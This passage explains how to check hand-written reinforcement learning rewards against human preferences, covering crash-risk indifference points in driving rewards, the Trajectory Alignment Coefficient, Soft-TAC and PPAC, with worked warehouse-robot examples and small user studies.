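G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

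Here G is the return of a trajectory. The tolerated crash risk is 1 − p. If the car crashes less often than that, driving has a higher average return than not driving.

One of the two rewards that passed the preference check comes from a paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, and that a car that doesn't move waits out the 20-second time limit:

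- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

The reward therefore favours driving unless the car crashes on more than 16.5% of its trips. At that rate, it completes about five crossings for each crash. The route is about 20 metres long, so the car drives roughly 110 metres per collision.

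The equation can also be solved for the collision penalty that matches an acceptable crash risk. With the other numbers unchanged, a risk of q requires a penalty of 1.8/q − 0.9. For one crash in 100,000 crossings, the penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10, which few people would guess from a list of weights.

Other parts of the reward affect the tolerated risk too. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit for intersections with a blocked view. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, waiting now loses 3 points instead of 1, and the tolerated crash risk rises from 16.5% to 35%, even though the collision penalty hasn't changed.

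The other reward that passed the preference check was for driving among pedestrians, and it is neutral at about one collision per kilometre. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but the formula gives about −2,342, which produces the published result.) Even under this reward, the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still be rated acceptable. That estimate is rough, since it multiplies the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, but the gap is too large for the imprecision to change the conclusion.

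A common defence of small collision penalties is that large ones teach the car to stay still. Under a realistic penalty, an agent that crashes on half its trips would earn the most reward by not driving, and so would never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty that defines the task should stay fixed, while the penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it already drives. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising a small penalty to its true value during training, much as MacGlashan and colleagues did for their walker.

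### A score for a whole ranking

Comparing two or three trajectories by hand is easy, but a designer with dozens needs a summary. Several earlier metrics compare a coded reward with the correct one, which is no help to someone who doesn't have the correct one. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares it with a person's preferences instead:

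TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

The letters count pairs of trajectories:

- P: pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order
- Q: pairs that they put in opposite orders
- X₀: pairs that tie only under the reward
- Y₀: pairs that tie only in the person's ranking

The TAC is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic, applied to rewards. It runs from −1, when every pair of trajectories is reversed, to 1, when every pair agrees. Without ties, it equals the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a TAC of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs agree.

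A tie under the reward lowers the score less than a reversal does. Suppose a person ranks a clean trip first, a trip with three contacts second and a trip that never arrives third. If the contact term is missing, the two trips that arrive may have equal returns. Then P = 2, Q = 0, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, so the score is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. If the reward reversed those two trips instead, the score would be (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

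The ranking can include policies or gambles as well as single trajectories. The reward ranks these by average return, so the same score can incorporate the idea behind indifference points. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. If so, one of the six pairs among these four items is reversed, which gives a TAC of 0.67.

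### The robot's ranking

Suppose a person watches several trips by each of the robot's five policies and ranks the policies in this order: Careful, Trained, Midway, Untrained, Leaning. The intended reward ranks them the same way, so its TAC is 1.

With the sign error, the TAC depends heavily on whether the set includes the leaning policy. Without that policy, only Careful and Trained are in the wrong order, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Adding Leaning, which has the highest coded return, creates four more pairs, all reversed, and the TAC falls to (5 − 5)/10 = 0.

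With the weight error, the TAC across all five policies is 0.8, and the one reversed pair is again Careful and Trained. A designer who looked only at the score might accept it, even though the robot hits racks six times on every trip. The reversed pair is much more informative because it shows that the coded reward ranks six contacts above five extra units of energy, so the designer knows to check the ratio between those two weights.

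A perfect score can also be misleading. Careful and Trained swap ranks only when the contact penalty is below about 0.083, and Trained and Midway swap only when it is above about 4.33. Any contact penalty between those values gives a TAC of 1, even 0.1, which is 20 times too small.

The designer can look for such gaps by breaking the reward on purpose and checking whether the score drops. The table shows the effect of adding each fault to the intended reward while keeping the person's ranking the same.

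| Deliberate fault | TAC |
|---|---|
| Progress reversed | 0.2 |
| Arrival reversed | 0.6 |
| Contacts reversed | 0 |
| Energy reversed | 1 |
| Contact penalty 100 times too small | 0.8 |
| Contact penalty 20 times too small | 1 |
| Contact penalty 100 times too large | 0.4 |

Ranking these five policies can't reveal a reversed energy term, because their differences in energy use are worth too few points to change the order. Comparing two trips that differ only in energy use would reveal it. Comparing trips that trade one contact against 15 or 25 units of energy would reveal the penalty that is 20 times too small.

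### Choosing the trajectories

As the robot's sign error shows, this check depends on including the right bad behaviour. A designer who has never seen the robot lean on a rack might not think to include that. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trajectories, and produced theirs by partly training agents on different reward functions. Human demonstrations are another source. For the warehouse robot, a policy trained briefly to maximise contacts would have supplied the missing example.

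It also helps to compare successes with each other and failures with each other, because almost any reward will rank a success above a failure. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a Lunar Lander study in which one author compared 148 pairs of video clips, some showing two good landings and some two failures. The author preferred a quick crash, which saved fuel, to a long hover before an inevitable crash. Preferences like this matter early in training, when nearly every trajectory is a failure.

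Muslimani and colleagues also tested how many trajectories are enough. They scored 54 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, the small grid world from Booth and colleagues' experiments, using 1,200 trajectories, then rescored them using smaller samples. The table shows how closely the smaller samples reproduced the original order of the reward functions, averaged over 50 draws.

| Trajectories | Rank correlation with the scores from 1,200 |
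|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.83 means that comparing two rewards on 12 trajectories picks the same one as comparing them on 1,200 about 91% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test used one fixed layout of a task whose reward has only four numbers. A reward with ten terms has many more ratios to test, and 12 trajectories may not test several of them.

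### Labour and mistakes

Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. People can avoid most of these comparisons by sorting, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C doesn't need to compare A with C. Sorting 12 trajectories takes about 30 comparisons. However, one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place relative to several others.

The TAC formula also works with incomplete rankings, so a designer can ask only about the pairs that test a particular sign or ratio. For the robot, 10 well-chosen pairs might reveal more than a full ranking of 12 random trips.

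People make mistakes, especially when two trajectories are similar or the video doesn't show what matters. If a person gives the wrong answer on 10% of pairs at random, a perfect reward will score about 0.8, because it will agree with the person on 90% of the pairs and disagree on 10%. The reward with the robot's weight error also scores 0.8, so the score alone can't separate the two cases. The designer can probably separate them by showing the person each reversed pair again, with the contact count and energy use on screen. If the person keeps the same preference, the designer should look at the weights.

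Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score will mislead if the ranking doesn't reflect what the person really believes. Two people may also have good reasons to rank the same trips differently. A warehouse manager might accept a scraped rack to save time, while a safety officer wouldn't. Having each of them rank the trips separately shows this disagreement, which a single weight would hide.

### Trajectories with different starting points

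A reward can also rank two trajectories differently from how people rank them just because they start in different states. This can happen even with the safe kind of shaping reward, which is the change in some score Φ attached to the state. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate values cancel, and in a task that never ends, only −Φ(starting state) remains. Two trajectories that begin in the same state therefore keep their order, as do two policies or gambles with the same distribution of starting states. But if two trajectories begin in different states, shaping can change their returns by different amounts, and Muslimani and colleagues prove that some choice of Φ will reverse their order.

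The robot's progress term has this form, so the problem affects even the intended reward. A clean trip that starts 5 metres from the shelf and uses 9 units of energy earns 5 + 10 − 0.9 = 14.1 points. The trained policy's 20-metre trip earns 15 points, despite its six contacts. A person would probably prefer the clean trip, and the designer would then record a reversed pair even though the reward has no error. The designer can avoid this false alarm by comparing only trips that start from the same point.

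### Choosing between two rewards

Two small studies have tested whether TAC helps people design rewards. In the 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards on behalf of an expert. Each participant first watched 12 trajectories in the expert's order. They then made four choices seeing only the reward functions, four also seeing each reward's TAC, and four seeing the TAC and a plot of where the rankings differed.

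A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the task metric, averaged over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

| Information | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 11.0 minutes |
| With TAC | 93% | 1.96 | 5.6 minutes |
| With TAC and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 6.6 minutes |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The times also exclude the work of ranking the trajectories. Without TAC, six of the 11 participants did no better than chance, while three chose correctly every time.

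The study probably overstates how much TAC would help in practice. A program, not a human expert, ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger, the same metric that determined the correct answers. The results show that participants could use a score based on that metric, but not that a person's ranking would have been accurate enough to help.

Most of the choices were also between very different rewards. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward spent fewer than two steps per episode without hunger, compared with roughly 30 to 52 for the better one. The worse reward in each of those pairs gave points for being hungry but not thirsty, the same fault that made drinking forever the best policy for P25's reward. Detecting a weight twice as large as it should be would be a harder test.

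### Setting eight weights

The 2026 study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* was more realistic. Another group of 11 practitioners set all eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward, and a human expert had ranked the trajectories. Participants watched 15 of the 148 pairs to learn the expert's preferences. Each time they changed a weight, the screen showed the new return for both trajectories in every pair. Six participants also saw the TAC, while the other five, the control group, could check each pair by eye but had no summary score.

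The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad. The average was 63% for participants who saw the TAC and 20% for the control group (p = 0.042). The TAC group also reported a lower workload, 2.8 versus 4.1 on the seven-point scale.

The landing result is fragile. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an improvement, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The control group's whole average came from one person, whose agents landed 99% of the time. The other four people's agents never landed. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the result would have changed considerably.

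Some of these experienced practitioners gave individual weights the wrong sign. One person gave the lander 20 points for crashing. Two others put a positive weight on the change in distance to the pad, which rewards flying away from it. The instructions list this feature as "Progress toward the landing pad", so a positive weight may have looked natural. One of these two was in the TAC group and made the mistake despite seeing the score.

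Those three rewards had the three lowest scores:

| TAC of final reward | People | Share of landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.42 | 3 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.61 to 0.68 | 4 | 0%, 0%, 99%, 100% |
| 0.73 to 0.81 | 4 | 17%, 60%, 99%, 100% |

This is good evidence that a low TAC can reveal a reversed sign on an important term. A moderate score was much less useful, since rewards that scored between 0.61 and 0.68 either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. The reward that led to 17% landings gave a safe landing a weight of 1,000 and every other term a weight of zero. It ranked trajectories fairly well, but an agent would rarely earn anything from it early in training. TAC measures how well a reward agrees with a ranking and doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from that reward.

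### Letting a program find the weights

Tuning was slow even with the score on screen, with participants trying 44 sets of weights on average in the TAC group and 50 in the control group. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* therefore also proposes Soft-TAC, a version of the score that a program can maximise automatically. TAC jumps when two trajectories change places and stays flat otherwise, so it gives a program no hint about which way to adjust a weight. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

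Soft-TAC = average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred trajectory 1 and −1 if they preferred trajectory 2. The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and α controls how quickly it approaches those limits. The robot's weight error puts Careful and Trained in the wrong order by 0.38 points, so with α = 1 the pair contributes −0.36 to the average. The sign error puts them in the wrong order by 12.5 points, so the pair contributes almost −1.

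The flat ends of the curve also limit the damage from mistaken answers. If the returns strongly contradict an answer, a small change in the weights hardly affects that pair, so the answer has little influence on which weights the program chooses. The paper proves that random mistakes don't change the best solution as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof applies as α grows without limit and assumes that some reward fits all the correct answers, but the experiments used α = 1.

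With weights learned from the 148 comparisons, Lunar Lander agents landed on the pad 70% of the time. The standard method for learning from preferences achieved 50%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the game's own reward achieved 100%. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a program learned from lap times how much to reward progress along the track. The learned weight was 7 instead of the default 1, and the average lap time fell from 276 to 271 seconds. A designer who prefers a hand-written reward could still check it against learned weights, looking for terms whose sign or relative size differs.

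### A rival score that ranks policies

In 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, criticised TAC for relying on comparisons between pairs, which they consider too coarse to separate a good reward from a mediocre one. Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), creates a longer ranking automatically:

1. A program learns to imitate the trajectories that people rejected, which gives a poor starting policy.
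2. From the trajectories that people preferred, it estimates how valuable each action would be to an expert.
3. It uses these estimates to improve the poor policy in small steps until it matches the expert. In theory, every step produces a better policy, so the order of the policies is known.
4. It runs the policies from the same starting states, ranks them by their return under the coded reward, and calculates the correlation with the known order.

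Wang and colleagues tested both scores on five rewards in two tasks, the DoorKey grid world and a simulated two-legged runner. TAC gave the same result in both tasks.

| Reward | TAC | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Correct, with safe shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
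| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

TAC gave a perfect score to two faulty rewards, which is a serious failure, but the trajectories in each task came from only two policies, one fully trained and one half-trained. Every comparison tested whether the reward scored good behaviour above mediocre behaviour, and even the faulty rewards did. The set contained no trajectories from an agent that pursued the unrelated goal. Muslimani and colleagues advise including such varied behaviour, which might have exposed both faults. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this choice of trajectories than against comparing trajectories in pairs.

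PPAC gets more out of a narrow set of examples, but it assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from a single optimal expert policy. It also needs a simulator or a robot to run the intermediate policies on, and enough data to estimate the expert's values accurately. With too little data, the policies may not improve at every step, and then their assumed order is wrong.

The intermediate policies also lie between the rejected behaviour and the expert's. If the warehouse robot's rejected trips were merely clumsy, probably none of the intermediate policies would lean on a rack, and PPAC could miss the sign error's worst consequence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is evidence for a reward only within the range of behaviour that the trajectories cover.
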